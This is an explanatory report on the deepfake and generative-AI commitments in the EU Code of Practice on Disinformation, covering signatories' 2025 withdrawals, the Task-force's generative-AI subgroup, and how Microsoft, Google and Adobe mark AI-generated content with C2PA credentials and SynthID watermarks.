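# Generative-AI and deepfake commitments in the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation

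## What the Code requires on manipulation, deepfakes and AI-generated content

The EU Code of Practice on Disinformation is a voluntary agreement in which online platforms, search engines, advertising firms, fact-checkers, research groups and technology companies promise specific steps against false and misleading content in the European Union. The first version dates from 2018, and 34 organisations signed the present text on 16 June 2022. Since July 2025 it has been called the Code of Conduct on Disinformation and has had a formal place under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online platforms. By February 2025 it had 42 signatories, according to *The Code*, an overview on the Transparency Centre website, where signatories publish their reports. The list includes Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Adobe, but not X or OpenAI.

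Three commitments relate to deepfakes, which are images, audio or video made or altered with AI that falsely appear authentic. Commitment 14 concerns manipulative behaviour, Commitment 15 concerns AI systems, and Commitment 20 concerns provenance, which is information about where content came from and how it was changed. The drafters finished these commitments five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. None of the three commitments requires companies to visibly label AI-generated content.

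### Signing and reporting

The Code has 128 measures, grouped under numbered commitments, and no large platform has accepted all of them. Each signatory judges which commitments and measures are relevant to its services, and lists those it accepts for each service in a subscription document. The preamble in the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), which contains the text as amended in October 2024, requires signatories to give reasons for whatever they decline. They must also discuss later changes with the Task-force, though the preamble does not require the Task-force's approval. The Task-force is a permanent body, chaired by the Commission, in which signatories develop and adapt the Code.

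Because companies sign the Code service by service, they can leave out their generative-AI tools. Google (2025) signed for Search, YouTube and its advertising business, but its subscription document has no entry for the Gemini chatbot or any of its image and video generators. Google's commitments therefore apply to the places where people find and watch content.

Signatories report in two forms. A qualitative reporting element (QRE) describes how a company carries out a measure, for example by summarising its policy on manipulated video. A service level indicator (SLI) is a figure, often given for each EU member state, such as the number of videos removed in Poland. Major platforms report every six months, as the European Commission notes, and other signatories once a year. Outsiders can compare SLIs between half-years or countries, while QREs mostly allow them to check that a policy exists.

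### Commitment 14: manipulative behaviour

Signatories to Commitment 14 promise to adopt or strengthen policies against misinformation and disinformation, and to agree with one another on which manipulative behaviours they do not allow. The commitment includes a list of eight:

- fake accounts, account takeovers and amplification by bots
- hack-and-leak operations
- impersonation
- "malicious deep fakes"
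- the purchase of fake engagement
- undisclosed paid messages by influencers
- accounts that take part in coordinated inauthentic behaviour
- user conduct that artificially inflates the reach of disinformation or the apparent support for it

Neither the commitment nor its measures define "malicious". The preamble excludes satire and parody from disinformation, so an obvious spoof of a politician is not covered. Otherwise, each company decides in its own policies what counts as malicious.

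Measure 14.1 commits companies to clear policies, informed by current evidence on the tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) of those who spread disinformation. Under Measure 14.2, companies publish an up-to-date list of those policies and report how they apply them. Under Measure 14.3, the Task-force must agree on a shared list of TTPs and update it every year, using an existing catalogue of disinformation methods called AMITT as the model. On the agreed list, deepfakes come under a broader entry, the deployment of deceptive manipulated media, which also covers "cheap fakes" made with ordinary editing software. A platform's figure for that entry may therefore include fakes made without AI.

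Commitment 14 is the only one of the three with quantitative indicators. For each tactic, technique or procedure (TTP), platforms report how many instances they identified and what action they took in each member state (SLI 14.2.1), and how many views and interactions the content drew before and after they acted (SLI 14.2.2). SLI 14.2.3 would measure how far fake accounts reach real users, but it has been marked "once available" since 2022. SLI 14.2.4 estimates the content's share of everything on the service. This figure is the most informative for deepfakes, because removal counts don't include what a platform missed. It is also the easiest to leave out, since companies have to report it only where they can compute it.

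Google accepted Commitment 14 for Search and YouTube on the condition that its policies need not match the TTPs one to one and that it can report approximate figures from readily available data. This is reasonable, since Google's rules predate the list of TTPs, but it makes Google's deepfake figures hard to compare with anyone else's.

### Commitment 15: AI systems

Commitment 15 applies to companies that build or run AI systems "and that disseminate" AI-made or manipulated content on their services. The "and" naturally means that a company must do both, which would cover a platform with its own generator but arguably not a company that only makes a generator and hosts no content. Yet Measure 15.1 concerns policies for AI systems that "generate or manipulate content", which suggests that the drafters had toolmakers in mind as well.

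These signatories promise to "take into consideration" the transparency obligations and the list of prohibited manipulative practices in the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. These are separate provisions that work differently.

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits, among other things, marketing or using an AI system that works through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. This prohibition applies if the system materially distorts people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Another prohibition protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation. The threshold is high, and most deepfakes would probably not meet it.

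Article 50's transparency duties apply to far more content and ban none of it. Companies that provide generative systems must mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect it as artificial. Anyone who uses such a system to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial, with lighter rules for evidently artistic or satirical work. People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes have no such duty. Article 50 also does not oblige platforms to label what their users upload. A separate code, published in June 2026, covers how companies can carry out the marking and labelling duties.

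Measure 15.1 mixes the two articles. Signatories promise to "establish or confirm" policies against *prohibited* manipulative practices, which is the language of Article 5, but the examples given are warning users and proactively detecting manipulative content, which sound more like transparency. A company could read the measure narrowly and report only on the rare system that Article 5 forbids. TikTok (2025) took a wider view in its subscription document, describing the focus of Commitment 15 as its policies, processes and tools for labelling AI-generated content and responding to it when it is harmful. Measure 15.2 instead covers the algorithms that companies themselves use to detect and moderate content, which must be trustworthy, respect users' rights and not manipulate anyone.

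Each of these measures has one qualitative reporting element (QRE) and no service level indicator (SLI). A company meets the reporting duty by describing its policies, which may be ones it already had, since the Code lets it "confirm" existing policies. It does not have to disclose how many videos it labelled, how many it missed or how often it labelled genuine footage by mistake. Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the Commission, tried to close this gap in June 2023 by calling for labels on AI-generated content, and a Task-force subgroup on generative AI followed.

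The wording of Commitment 15 has hardly changed. *The Strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation 2022* (2022) committed signatories to consider the obligations in the "proposal for" an AI Act. The version of October 2024 omits those two words and adds a footnote with the number of the regulation. The AI Act itself, however, changed a great deal between the proposal and the final regulation. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have required people who made deepfakes to disclose them, but it did not require providers to mark output in machine-readable form. Its ban on manipulation covered subliminal techniques but not deceptive ones in general. Lawmakers added both the marking duty and the broader ban during the negotiations. Signatories who kept Commitment 15 therefore had a wider set of rules to consider, though what they had to do about those rules did not change.

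The amended preamble also gives the law precedence where a commitment overlaps with a legal obligation, and it now lists the AI Act by name among the laws concerned. For companies already bound by Article 50, Commitment 15 adds little beyond a reporting requirement. It matters more for platforms as hosts, a role Article 50 does not cover.

### Commitment 20: provenance

The provenance commitment is in the chapter on empowering users. Signatories promise to give users tools to check the origin, editing history, authenticity or accuracy of digital content. Measure 20.1 commits them to developing technical solutions, such as new tools or open standards, and Measure 20.2 to joining or supporting the bodies that work on such standards. The Code's example in both measures is C2PA, an industry standard for attaching signed provenance data to files. Users see this data under the name Content Credentials.

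Commitment 20 also has only QREs. Companies report progress, milestones and barriers under Measure 20.1 and the organisations they have joined under Measure 20.2. A signatory could fulfil Measure 20.2 by paying a membership fee and providing a link.

LinkedIn (2025), which belongs to Microsoft but files its own document, objected that Measure 20.1 would oblige it to "develop" provenance technology. It preferred to adopt what better-placed companies had built, including C2PA. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin-based organisation that is itself a signatory, rejects this reading in its brief *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* because the Code names C2PA as a suitable solution. The wording of the measure supports LinkedIn, since it gives C2PA as an example of something to develop. But the reporting element also covers milestones in implementation, so a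 company that had only adopted C2PA would have had something to report.

### From promise to audit

Until 2025, a company that neglected its commitments risked little more than criticism. Three articles of the DSA changed that. Article 45 covers codes of conduct on systemic risks, including negative effects on elections and public debate. According to Hermanns in *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice* (2025), the signatories asked for recognition under this article in October 2024, and the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, endorsed the request on 13 February 2025. The recognition took effect on 1 July 2025.

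Article 35 of the DSA obliges very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to reduce the systemic risks they identify. The measures it lists include cooperation through codes of conduct and prominent markings on deepfakes. The Code itself does not call for such labels.

Under Article 37, the same companies pay for an independent audit every year. It covers their duties under the DSA and any commitments they have made under a code of conduct. For the Code, the auditor therefore tests only the measures that a company accepted in its subscription document. The company also supplies the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and the preamble allows for differences between signatories. If the auditor reports a negative finding, the company has a month to act on the recommendations and report back. Adobe and the smaller signatories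 file reports but are not subject to this audit.

The Code is still formally voluntary. Hermanns describes it as a voluntary code of conduct, and any signatory may leave by notifying the Task-force. Democracy Reporting International argues that the largest platforms have less choice than this suggests. A platform that declines a commitment must still reduce the risk and, in the organisation's view, must demonstrate that its alternative works at least as well. The organisation also reads Recital 104 of the DSA to mean that an unexplained refusal to take part can amount to a potential violation. The recital is somewhat weaker than that. Regulators may take such a refusal into account when they decide whether a platform has broken the law, and taking part does not prove compliance. The European Commission has since called the Code a "significant and meaningful benchmark" of DSA compliance.

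LinkedIn complained that audits make flexible promises rigid. To satisfy its auditor on the DSA phrase "without undue delay", it had to set one time limit for all cases, although what counts as undue depends on the circumstances. It feared that phrases in the Code such as "media literacy" and "safe design practices" would be treated the same way. Democracy Reporting International replies that the Code, with its QREs and SLIs, is easier to audit than the DSA's general provisions. That is convincing for Commitment 14, which has figures, but much less so for Commitment 15, where an auditor must decide whether a company has taken a law "into consideration". LinkedIn kept Commitment 15 despite its concerns about audits.

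TikTok also retained the commitment, but noted that the audit of it does not cover TikTok's compliance with the AI Act. On that view, an auditor examines TikTok's labelling policies and tools, while the authorities that enforce the Act assess whether TikTok complies with it.

### What the companies dropped in January 2025

The October 2024 amendments were small, and the Transparency Centre describes the changes to the preamble as minimal. In 2022, signatories agreed to review their subscriptions and consider adding commitments. The amended text also provides for "unsubscribing" from commitments that are no longer relevant, pertinent and practicable. The large platforms used that option widely in January 2025, before the audits could begin.

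Democracy Reporting International compared the old and new documents for eleven services and found that the average number of accepted measures had fallen by 31 per cent, from about 77 to 53. Accepted measures fell by 64 per cent for support to fact-checkers, 55 per cent for political advertising and 52 per cent for support to researchers, but by only about 11 per cent in the chapter that contains Commitments 14 and 15.

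Google withdrew from all the fact-checking and political advertising measures. TikTok, which prohibits political advertising, also withdrew from the measures on it and from some of the fact-checking measures. Microsoft's services more than halved the number of measures they had signed up to, and LinkedIn and Bing withdrew from all those on fact-checking. Meta made the smallest cuts, withdrawing Facebook and Instagram from the measures on a shared repository of fact-checks and on showing fact-checks to users. Every platform withdrew from Commitment 27, which concerns an independent body to vet researchers who want data.

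On the commitments that concern deepfakes, the new documents of Google, TikTok and Microsoft leave the following position.

| Service | 14: manipulation | 15: AI systems | 20.1: provenance tools | 20.2: standards bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search and YouTube | Yes, with a condition | Yes | No | No |
| TikTok | Yes | Yes, with a note on audits | No | No |
| LinkedIn | No | Yes | No | Yes |
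| Bing | No | No | No | Yes |

None of the three appears among the withdrawals that Democracy Reporting International describes for Meta.

Some of the refusals in the table were not new. TikTok wrote that it would "remain unsubscribed" to Commitment 20 because provenance tools were still immature, though in the same entry it said it was the first in the industry to implement C2PA. Google explained that during the negotiations on the Code, signatories were encouraged but not expected to accept Commitment 20. This suggests that its refusal was also old, and Democracy Reporting International does not list it among Google's cuts. Both companies could still build provenance tools, but they had made no promise about them that an auditor could test.

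Bing's refusals are a bigger change. Democracy Reporting International counts Commitments 14 and 15 among Bing's withdrawals. In Bing's document, Microsoft flagged the refusals that were unchanged since 2022, but it did not flag these two or Measure 20.1. It argued that the behaviours in Commitment 14 are specific to social media, and that Commitment 15 does not fit because Bing does not "disseminate" content. It offered to work on better wording in the Task-force. Microsoft's *EU Code of Conduct on Disinformation March 2026 Report* (2026), which covers Bing for the second half of 2025, is still based on the same subscription.

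LinkedIn declined Commitment 14 for another reason. It would have to compile metrics that, in its view, do not suit how people use LinkedIn and would not materially reduce disinformation there. It stayed in the other commitment, which does not require metrics.

### A fake video of a candidate

Suppose that a week before a national election, a campaign worker uses a video generator in Bing to make a clip of a rival candidate admitting to taking bribes, then posts it on TikTok.

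Microsoft has not accepted Commitment 14, Commitment 15 or Measure 20.1 for Bing. Under Measure 20.2, it must report which provenance initiatives Bing has joined or supported. It does not have to report how many clips the generator produced, how many carried provenance data or how many requests for fake clips of politicians it refused. Article 50 of the AI Act is stricter. It requires the provider of the generator to mark the clip in machine-readable form and the campaign worker, who is acting professionally, to disclose that the clip is fake.

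TikTok must report much more. Under Commitment 14, it must describe its policy on malicious deepfakes and its efforts to detect them. If it finds the clip, it adds one to that country's count of deceptive manipulated media and reports the clip's views before and after it acted under the next indicator. Under Commitment 15, TikTok describes its policies on AI-generated content and on its moderation algorithms, without figures. It has not committed under the Code to letting viewers check where the clip came from. If TikTok never notices the clip, only an estimate of prevalence could reflect it, and TikTok must provide that estimate only where possible.

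Reports under the Code would contain less information about the clip if the worker had used other services. If the worker had used a generator from OpenAI, which has not signed the Code, no toolmaker would have to report under it. If the worker had posted the clip on YouTube, it might be counted in an approximate figure that also covers other violations. If the worker had posted it on LinkedIn, LinkedIn would have to describe its policies on AI-generated content, but not report the number of deepfakes or how many people watched them.

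## The June 2023 call for labels and the subgroup on generative AI

On 5 June 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the signatories met for the fifth plenary session of the Task-force. Věra Jourová, the Commission's vice-president for values and transparency, attended with Roberto Viola, the head of its digital policy department. The agenda included fact-checking, researchers' access to data, tools for users and recent advances in generative AI, according to Pingen's *Signatories and Commission Assess Strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation*. Before the meeting, Jourová had complained that progress was "too slow" on crucial points.

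Twitter, now X, did not attend the meeting because it had left the Code in late May. According to The European Conservative, 44 companies and organisations were there. Jourová told reporters that Twitter "chose confrontation", according to Al Jazeera's *AI-generated content should be labelled, EU commissioner says*. Her requests to signatories that day would not bind Twitter or OpenAI, which had not signed the Code.

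### Safeguards for toolmakers, labels for platforms

Jourová said after the meeting that generative AI could be "a force for good" but had "dark sides", according to BNN Bloomberg's *EU urges Big Tech to alert users about AI's dark sides*. She asked signatories that build generative AI into their services, as Google did with its Bard chatbot, to add safeguards so that malicious users could not produce disinformation with it. She also asked signatories whose services could spread AI-generated disinformation to detect it and clearly label it for users. She wanted the companies to report on their safeguards in July.

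Press coverage often blurred the distinction between safeguards for chatbots and labels for AI-generated content. Al Jazeera assigned the labelling to companies that deploy tools such as ChatGPT and Bard, and BNN Bloomberg wrote that companies should label the services, not the content. The Decoder described the safeguards that chatbot providers would need. Birchard (2023), in *AI content*, reported the call for labels on photos, videos and text, and named Facebook, YouTube and TikTok among the platforms it was meant for.

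Jourová's second request was much harder to carry out than her first. A company that runs a generator knows that the output is artificial and can mark it immediately, whereas a platform receives files from many tools, often unmarked, and has to work out which ones are artificial. Text is especially difficult because anyone can copy it without its metadata.

Neither request was in the Code, which only commits signatories to take the AI Act into consideration. Jourová wanted the label "immediately", according to Agence Europe, but the AI Act could not require one that soon. Parliament had yet to hold its plenary vote, and BNN Bloomberg expected companies would probably not have to comply until 2026. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the transparency duties, more than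 three years after Jourová's appeal.

Some reporters understood Jourová to want the Code itself changed. The Decoder mentioned an explicit paragraph on generative AI, and MLex published *Widen disinformation code to cover 'deep fakes', EU commissioner Jourová says* (2023). However, Commitment 14 of the Code already named malicious deepfakes.

Jourová also addressed the objection that labels interfere with free speech. She considered it the EU's job to defend freedom of expression but saw no such right "for the machines", according to Table.Media's *Companies should flag AI-generated content* (2023). This is a fair answer for a bot that posts on its own, but a weaker one for a person who makes a satirical clip with a video generator, since that person does have that right. A label leaves the clip online, though, so it interferes little unless the platform also shows the clip to fewer people.

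In a first assessment on 26 September 2023, Jourová commended the major platforms for "starting to put in place safeguards" that tell users when content is synthetic, and urged them to "intensify" the work because the risks were particularly high around elections. Akin Gump's *Signatories to the Code of Practice on Disinformation Fight Online Disinformation* (2023) noted that the signatories' reports on the previous six months were still to come, so outsiders could not yet check her praise.

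### How the subgroup began

Most of what is publicly known about the subgroup comes from its critics. The Republican-majority US House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed ten technology companies for their correspondence with foreign governments about content moderation. In February 2026, it published a selection, with many names redacted, alongside a staff report, *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026).

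According to that report, Jourová asked Task-force members in June 2023 whether they wanted to "open a new subgroup on Generative AI". Google employees discussed the question by email on 22 June. One wrote that the company did not "really have a choice" about joining. Another explained that such groups set their agendas under "(strong) impetus" from the Commission, and that the Commission pressed hard for its own view when it disagreed with the companies.

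The Commission's next message, dated 25 July 2023, is in the House Judiciary Committee's *Disinformation Code Exhibits*. It went to more than forty people, including staff of Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok, Adobe and Vimeo, fact-checkers such as Maldita and Newtral, the research group AI Forensics, and the French and Slovak media regulators. Several signatories had volunteered to chair the subgroup, so the Commission proposed choosing the chairs at the first meeting in September. It left the subgroup's scope, purpose and deliverables to be decided at the first meetings.

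Four organisations became coordinators: Google, Microsoft, Democracy Reporting International and Logically, a British company that uses AI to track disinformation. Meta and TikTok were on the mailing list but did not coordinate.

The subgroup worked slowly. The Commission scheduled a meeting for 22 November, and Microsoft drafted a summary of the subgroup's activity for the December plenary, for which the Commission suggested a presentation of about three minutes. On 18 December the members received draft terms of reference, with a warning that the four coordinators had not fully agreed on them. The next meeting, on 11 January 2024, was to include a Commission official who worked on the AI Act. The agenda for 22 February, seven months after the July message, still began with "Agreement on finalised Terms of Reference".

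That agenda also set aside 30 to 45 minutes for the main disinformation problems that generative AI raises. It included plans for a meeting in late April on how the companies' March reports dealt with generative AI, and one in late May with platform experts.

### Content or behaviour

The coordinators' differences became apparent in May 2024, when they planned the meeting with experts. Their emails are in the second part of the House Judiciary Committee's *Disinformation Code Exhibits*.

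Logically wanted to discuss behaviour (who is spreading a clip and how, for instance through a network of false accounts) as well as content (whether the clip is fake). Judging content alone can miss a deceptive campaign that uses genuine footage, or flag a fake clip that is a harmless joke. Google agreed that both approaches were useful and considered the behavioural one more "future proof" because it depends less on the technology. It added that most of the methods in other parts of the Code also worked against AI-generated disinformation.

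Democracy Reporting International proposed other topics: political bias in AI models, the detection of AI-generated disinformation, and hallucination, in which a model produces false statements that nobody intended. It was willing to discuss behaviour but was "not so sure" what about it was specific to generative AI.

That doubt was reasonable, because Commitment 14 already covers false accounts and coordinated campaigns, whatever tools their operators use. If behaviour is what matters, the Code needs few new rules for generative AI. Jourová's request for labels rests on the opposite view, that users should know when content is artificial, whoever spreads it.

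The coordinators also emphasized provenance to different degrees. Microsoft described Content Credentials, which it worked on with Adobe, as an important part of its work. Adobe had offered to send a technical expert. Google's representative, who sat on C2PA's steering committee, supported hearing from the expert but wanted another speaker on other techniques, because secure metadata was only "one of the available technical options". Democracy Reporting International hoped that Meta would explain why synthetic audio and video were hard to detect.

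By 23 May they had a draft agenda for a two-hour meeting on 3 June, three days before the European elections began. Just over an hour would go to detecting and reacting to AI-generated disinformation, under the heading "C2PA and beyond". This part would include five-minute statements from Adobe, a German researcher on automated detection and a Google expert. Another 35 minutes would go to preventing hallucination. Democracy Reporting International had suggested leaving behaviour, and perhaps risk assessment, for a later meeting.

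The draft has no item on what labels platforms should show users. Hallucination differs from the problem Jourová had raised because it does not require a malicious user. At the end of the email thread, the organisers were still looking for speakers on hallucination.

### What the subgroup produced

The published emails about the subgroup contain plans, drafts and invitations, but no finished guidance, new indicator or revised reporting template. The October 2024 amendments to the Code did not add a paragraph on generative AI or a service level indicator for Commitment 15.

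A finished document might have stayed confidential anyway. When the fact-checking subgroup negotiated its own terms in July 2023, one proposal was to keep a planned document inside the Task-force unless the signatories agreed to release it. Another was a Code-wide assurance that the Commission would not use subgroup documents to judge companies' compliance.

The subgroup's clearest effect was on reporting. On 1 March 2024, two weeks before the next reports were due, the Commission emailed all signatories. It asked for "strong reporting" on elections and generative AI, citing the discussions in the groups on both topics. It wanted companies to describe their AI measures in the chapter on the European elections as well, to help "showcase the important efforts" they were making. The email contained no specific questions or requests for figures, so companies could choose what to present.

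The labels that platforms introduced in this period are difficult to credit to the subgroup. On 19 March 2024, Google told the Commission about a YouTube tool, launched the day before, that creators use to disclose realistic AI-generated content. Google called the update "not specifically focused on disinformation" and did not mention the subgroup. The Commission's requests may have encouraged such steps, but the timing alone does not prove it.

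The Commission gave more specific guidance in its 2024 election guidelines under the DSA. As the House Judiciary Committee quotes them, the guidelines advised very large platforms to adapt their terms to "significantly decrease the reach and impact" of AI-generated disinformation. This went further than Jourová's request for labels because it meant showing the content to fewer people.

### The dispute over coercion

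The House Judiciary Committee's majority argues that the Code was "neither voluntary nor consensus-driven" and that the Commission used the Task-force to make companies censor lawful speech. Google's emails are central to its case. It also cites a June 2022 Commission post saying that non-compliant companies could be fined up to 6 per cent of global turnover once the DSA backed up the Code. In September 2024 a senior Commission official reminded signatories that refusing to join could count against a platform under the DSA. The Committee counts at least 94 Task-force meetings between 2022 and 2024 and treats them as opportunities to pressure companies.

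The Commission has consistently presented the Code as voluntary and denies regulating speech outside Europe. The Committee itself cites an August 2024 letter from Thierry Breton, then internal market commissioner, for the Commission's position that the DSA applies only in the EU.

Google's emails are good evidence that its staff felt obliged to join this subgroup, but weaker evidence for the Committee's broader claim, which applies the remark about having no choice to "the companies" and to the EU's voluntary initiatives in general. One caption in the report also dates the remark to after the Commission had created the subgroup, but according to its main text, Jourová was still asking whether signatories wanted one. The July message suggests that several were keen enough to offer to chair it.

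The Committee says the subgroup met at least three times and cites three documents. One of them, the July message, announces a first meeting for September. The total may still be right, because the Committee did not count the invitation for 22 February, though an invitation doesn't prove that the meeting took place.

Other emails in the House Judiciary Committee's exhibits suggest that companies could resist to some extent. In July 2023 Microsoft complained of the "tremendous workload" from eight other groups and three upcoming ones, and asked to limit the fact-checking subgroup to tasks that the Code explicitly gave the Task-force. That November, the Commission wrote to the largest platforms about a "substantial drop in engagement" in the subgroup on crises and invited them to take a more active role.

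The Committee also writes that the Commission "has consistently called for aggressive censorship" of AI-generated content. The election guidelines give this claim some support if reducing the reach of lawful content counts as censorship, but the emails about the generative-AI subgroup do not support it. In the emails, Commission staff arrange meetings and ask for documents and fuller reports, while the coordinators choose the topics and speakers. Nobody from the Commission asks a company to remove, restrict or label a particular post.

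## Marking content where it is made: Microsoft, Google and Adobe

Jourová's first request in June 2023 was for safeguards in generative AI tools. Microsoft, Google and Adobe all make image generators and have signed the Code, though their signatures do not always cover those generators. Microsoft and Adobe mark AI images mainly with signed provenance data attached to the file, while Google developed a watermark embedded in the content.

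### Signed provenance data

Adobe and Microsoft were among the founders of the coalition behind C2PA. It released version 1.0 of its standard in January 2022, according to Microsoft's *Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2023), the company's report for January to June 2023. An image generator that follows the standard works roughly like this:

1. The generator writes a short record of which tool made the image, when, and that the tool used AI.
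2. It computes a hash of the image, a long number that changes if anything in the image data changes, and adds it to the record.
3. It signs the record with the company's secret key and stores it in the image file, together with a certificate that identifies the company.
4. If someone edits the image in a program that supports C2PA, the program adds another signed record that refers to the earlier one.

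To read the data, a website or app checks the signature against the certificate and recomputes the hash. If someone has changed the image without adding a record, the two hashes differ and the check fails. Nobody can forge a record from Microsoft without Microsoft's key.

Removing the record is much easier than forging it. A screenshot creates a new file without it, many services discard metadata when they re-encode uploads, and free software can delete it. The result looks like any other image without credentials, so their absence proves nothing. Valid credentials don't prove that a picture is truthful either, because a camera can correctly sign a photograph of a staged scene or of a screen showing a deepfake.

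Adobe's "durable" credentials back up signed metadata with an invisible watermark and a digital fingerprint, according to RTTNews' *Adobe Introduces Content Authenticity App For Creators*. The watermark can carry an identifier that leads to a stored copy of the credentials. The fingerprint is a compact description of the image's appearance that software can match against a database even after small changes to the image. Both methods work only if someone has stored a copy and the viewer's software looks for it.

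### Watermarks

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced a watermark called SynthID in August 2023. For images, one neural network makes changes to the pixels that are too small to see, and another looks for the resulting pattern. Deleting the image's metadata does not remove the watermark. Google designed it to withstand cropping, filters and compression. It usually survives a screenshot, but heavy editing or a deliberate attack can destroy it.

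For text, SynthID places the watermark in the choice of words. A language model writes one word at a time, choosing each from several likely options, and the watermark uses a secret key to favour some of them. In a simplified version, the key favours half of the possible words at each step. A 200-word text without the watermark would then contain about 100 favoured words, give or take 7. A text with 120 is almost three times that margin above the average, so it probably has the watermark. In a 20-word text, the same preference produces 12 favoured words instead of 10, a difference that often occurs by chance. Google's method is more elaborate, but it too is less reliable on short texts, and a thorough rewrite or translation removes much of the signal.

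A watermark like SynthID carries much less information than a signed record. It indicates that Google's AI made or altered something, but not who used the AI or what they changed. SynthID's detector also can't detect images from another company's generator unless that company uses the same watermark.

Companies have used two simpler marks as well: unsigned metadata tags, such as those of the press-photo standard IPTC, and visible icons.

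| Mark | Screenshot | Re-encoding | Removal of metadata | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPTC tag | Lost | Often lost | Lost | Anyone can change it |
| Signed C2PA data | Lost | Often lost | Lost | Easy to remove |
| Invisible watermark | Usually survives | Usually survives | Survives | Needs the right detector |
| Visible icon | Survives | Survives | Survives | Easy to crop out |

### Microsoft: Bing and Copilot

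In the first half of 2023, Microsoft still subscribed to Commitments 15 and 20 in full for Bing. It had just launched Bing Chat, later renamed Copilot, and Bing Image Creator. Microsoft reported that it had tested both before launch and released them in stages. Image Creator blocked prompts that seemed likely to produce a harmful image and warned the user. The terms of use prohibited creating disinformation, and repeat offenders could lose access. For chat answers, Microsoft used filters and hidden instructions to the model to keep out content it considered "low authority".

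Microsoft marked each image with a small Bing icon in the bottom left corner. It also wrote that all images from Image Creator "will have content provenance indicators present", and planned to improve its provenance tools. Later that year it added Content Credentials, which MediaPost's *Microsoft Bing Integrates Content Credentials For AI-Generated Images* called an "invisible digital watermark" that followed C2PA and confirmed when the image was made. The mark may be less durable than that name suggests, because removing an image's metadata also removes the signed C2PA data. In a reply to US senator Mark Warner, Microsoft said that it added credentials to all images from Image Creator, Designer and Copilot.

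The European Commission noted that platforms had reported on their generative-AI safeguards in this round, but it wanted "more targeted, complete and meaningful data" from the reports as a whole (*Code of Practice on Disinformation*, 2023). Microsoft's entries on AI systems and provenance described policies and tools but gave no figures.

The entries later became shorter. Microsoft's *Report March 2025* (2025) still had a section on Commitment 14 for Bing. Microsoft's *Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025), which covers January to June 2025, kept only Commitment 16, on sharing information about threats, in that chapter. The report for July to December 2025 is similar, although Bing's generative features had grown to include AI summaries above search results, a fully generative Copilot Search and Bing Video Creator.

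The only remaining text on marking is a short entry under Measure 20.2, where Microsoft says that it has continued to improve provenance measures for images and videos and that C2PA standards "are being integrated" into its image services. This is vaguer than its 2023 promise to put indicators on every image. Readers of the new report cannot tell how many images Microsoft marks or whether every video has credentials, though the change in wording probably does not mean that it marks fewer images now.

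The report describes safeguards in more detail. If Copilot Search detects that a prompt or answer may be misleading, it can withhold the answer, change the subject or send the user to ordinary search results. During the Dutch, Czech and Irish elections in the second half of 2025, Bing restricted AI answers on certain election topics. It also used blocklists and classifiers (programs that sort content into categories) to limit images of politicians.

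Microsoft gives no count of blocked prompts or withheld answers. However, it said in its February 2025 report under the DSA that it tracked error rates for its classifiers, including how often they blocked too much or too little (Microsoft, 2025). Publishing those rates would make the safeguards much easier to judge.

The figures in the newest report concern searches about the war in Ukraine. Microsoft says it intervened against unreliable results for 43,511 user queries in the European Economic Area in the second half of 2025. It makes the same interventions in Copilot Search but does not report them separately. Its EU total of 30,277 is also wrong, because its own figures for the member states add up to 41,142.

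Microsoft runs a web page where candidates and election authorities can report deepfakes of themselves. The company says it has never received an "actionable report" of deceptive AI targeting elections on its platforms. Bing also received no notifications through the Task-force's rapid response system for elections in that half-year. The lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody used Bing's generators for election deepfakes, because candidates usually find a fake on social media and can't easily trace it to Bing if its credentials are gone.

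Bing's report describes safeguards for the search version of Copilot. It does not cover the Copilot chatbot that Microsoft launched as a separate consumer service on 1 October 2024.

### Google: Gemini and SynthID

Jourová's request concerned chatbots like Bard, which Google later renamed Gemini. Google's *Code of Practice on Disinformation*, its report for January to June 2023, covers only Search, YouTube and advertising. Bard's absence is partly excusable because it did not reach the EU until July 2023, but Google's report for January to June 2025 still covers only the same three services.

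In the 2023 report, Google promised that it would soon build watermarking and metadata into its latest generative AI models. Over the next year, it would add IPTC tags to images generated by its AI, and creators and publishers would be able to add similar tags so that Search could label their images. Google started on the watermarking promise with SynthID, which followed within months of the reporting period.

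On Commitment 15, Google repeated its January 2023 entry on manipulated media for Search, saying there was "no new information to share now". The entry describes a ban on deceptive audio, video and images in Search features, which applies to content Google displays, not content its models generate. Google also declined both provenance measures in this report, so its later refusal was not a change of position.

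Google nevertheless joined the C2PA steering committee in 2024, as did Meta and OpenAI, according to Adobe's *Code of Practice on Disinformation*, a report on that year's European elections. C2PA can complement SynthID because its signed data can record the tool, date and edits, while SynthID's watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot.

Google described its chatbot safeguards outside the Code. Its *3 emerging practices for responsible generative AI* mentioned a "Google It" button that suggested searches for checking Bard's factual answers, and links for reporting problems. For the 2024 elections, Google decided to limit the election questions that Bard and its AI search would answer, but it did not specify which ones, according to Android Central's *Google makes a preemptive move for the 2024 election*.

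A chatbot that refuses to answer can't give voters a wrong date or a false claim about a candidate, but it also withholds correct answers. Without a list of restricted topics, outsiders can't tell whether the safeguard failed or Google meant to allow a particular answer.

### Adobe: Content Credentials and Firefly

Adobe reports under the Code as a technology company with an advertising business. Its *Report March 2026* (2026) lists Measures 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.6, which aim to keep advertising money away from disinformation. Adobe considers its work on Content Credentials particularly relevant to the Code's provenance commitment and urges other relevant signatories to accept that commitment. Google, TikTok, LinkedIn and Bing have all declined at least part of it.

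Adobe mainly reports the membership of the Content Authenticity Initiative, which it co-founded in 2019 to promote provenance tools. The initiative had over 3,300 members at the time of Adobe's report on the 2024 European elections and more than 5,500 in March 2026, an increase of about two thirds. This shows growing interest in provenance, but companies can join without marking their files.

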